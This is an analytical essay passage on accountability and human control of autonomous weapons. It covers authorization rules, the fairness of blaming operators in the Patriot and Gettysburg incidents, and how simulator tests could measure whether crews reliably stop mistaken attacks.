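Deveraux thinks the debate pays too much attention to the last moments of an attack. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in Deveraux's view they are always in control. The proposed rules would require the military to train and certify the people who plan or launch autonomous attacks, define what a commander must do to authorize one, restrict targets and situations, and hold people accountable for the missions they authorize. After an unintended attack, the military would also have to investigate and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

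This places responsibility at a stage when people have time to think. An officer planning a mission can check flight schedules, study the area and ask what errors the weapon tends to make, without having to stay alert through a long watch. This approach also fits Lewis's evidence from Afghanistan that better planning reduced civilian casualties.

But the framework stretches the word "control". Deveraux applies it to denying ground to an enemy, a job traditionally done by mines, and by this reasoning a soldier who buried a mine last year still controls it today. Choosing where and when to use a weapon gives real control over risk, but it does not let anyone respond if a school bus arrives. Planners can also be wrong for reasons they could not discover. Whoever put the Patriot battery on duty near Ali Al Salem may not have known how broad its missile profile was.

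Careful authorization is therefore useful as a second requirement where an override would work, but it cannot replace the override. It is also useful as the main requirement for weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

### Blaming an operator who could not have known

The UN draft includes the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and requires states to ensure individual accountability. Hardly anyone objects to the principle, but in practice it encourages investigators to look for a person to hold responsible, and the operator with the stop button is the easiest to find. Investigators already know which target was wrong, so they can pick out the clues that pointed to it. The operator had to find the same clues among everything else on the screen, perhaps in only seconds. The attempt to reprimand the Patriot tactical director roughly followed this pattern.

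The US nuclear regulator counts on a person to correct an error only under certain conditions, including a cue that reveals the error and enough time to correct it. Those conditions would make a fairer test. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no cue that it was friendly. In the Gettysburg case, the people under attack made a radio call that gave the carrier group's watch officer a clear cue, so blaming that officer is more reasonable, at least for the delay in ordering a halt.

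The vigilance research gives little support for punishing operators to keep the others alert, because even highly motivated people stop noticing rare events. Some commanders may still want to do it, but fear of punishment could make operators hold fire against real missiles or stop reporting near misses.

If the operator could not have known, responsibility moves to people who had more time to decide. For the Tornado, they include the people who left the missile profile so broad and those who sent the battery to work without its communications equipment. Each of them may have made a defensible decision, in which case no individual deserves punishment even though two airmen died. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint describes the resulting dispute, in which Russia and the United States think existing law is enough, while others see a gap because the law places duties on states and individuals,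 not machines.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is a persuasive reason to limit blame on individuals, but it does not excuse the state, which chose to buy the weapon and can accept responsibility without finding an individual to blame. The Senate draft's requirement to record target-selection data would help whether individuals or the state are held responsible, particularly if the records also showed what was on the operator's screen.

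### Testing whether crews can take over

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, reviewed 240 testing practices for AI agents that help commanders manage operations. These agents raise the same difficulty as autonomous weapons, though they are not weapons themselves. The review found that existing tests rely on four groups of assumptions: that testers can specify what a system will do, that it stays stable, that its parts work together as expected, and that people can supervise it. It assessed ways of testing the first three groups but not the fourth.

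The review left out supervisability for sensible reasons. Supervisability depends on the person and the machine together, so testing it requires experiments on people, which the review did not cover. It also depends on stability, since operators cannot learn how far to trust a system whose behaviour keeps changing. The review lists supervisability as a priority for future research, but the omission leaves a gap where official promises of human oversight most need evidence.

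For a weapon, a test could begin with a specific claim, for example that a certified crew will save at least 95 per cent of mislabelled friendly aircraft within the time the engagement allows. Trained crews would work a realistic watch in a simulator, with long quiet periods and an error they did not expect. Testers would need to measure several things:

- how many crews notice the error at all, and how long after the first sign
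- how long they take to give a command that would reach the weapon in time, not merely to touch a control
- whether they stop the right attack
- how often they hold fire against real missiles
- whether they know the weapon's current mode and what it will do next, which testers should ask in separate sessions so that the questions do not alert the crew

Counting mistaken holds is essential, because a crew that never let the weapon fire would save every friendly aircraft.

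Such a test would need many crews, because an error can surprise each crew only once. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 59 crews all succeeding would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. If all 59 succeeded, testers could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one takeover in 20 fails. If one crew failed, they would need 93 crews in total to say the same. To show that crews wrongly hold fire against fewer than one missile in 1,000, testers would need nearly 3,000 simulated missiles with no mistaken holds, or about 51 for each of the 59 crews. That number assumes the decisions are independent, but a badly trained crew would probably repeat its mistakes.

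The result would apply only to the conditions of the test. Crews in a simulator know that nobody will die, and a new software version can change the errors they have to catch. The August review recommends setting conditions under which test evidence expires. For a weapon, it could expire, for example, when the software is updated, when a new operating procedure like the standby rule of 2003 takes effect, or when experienced crew members leave.

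The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units also reported mistaken attacks that operators stopped in time, researchers could begin to check the simulator results against real takeovers.
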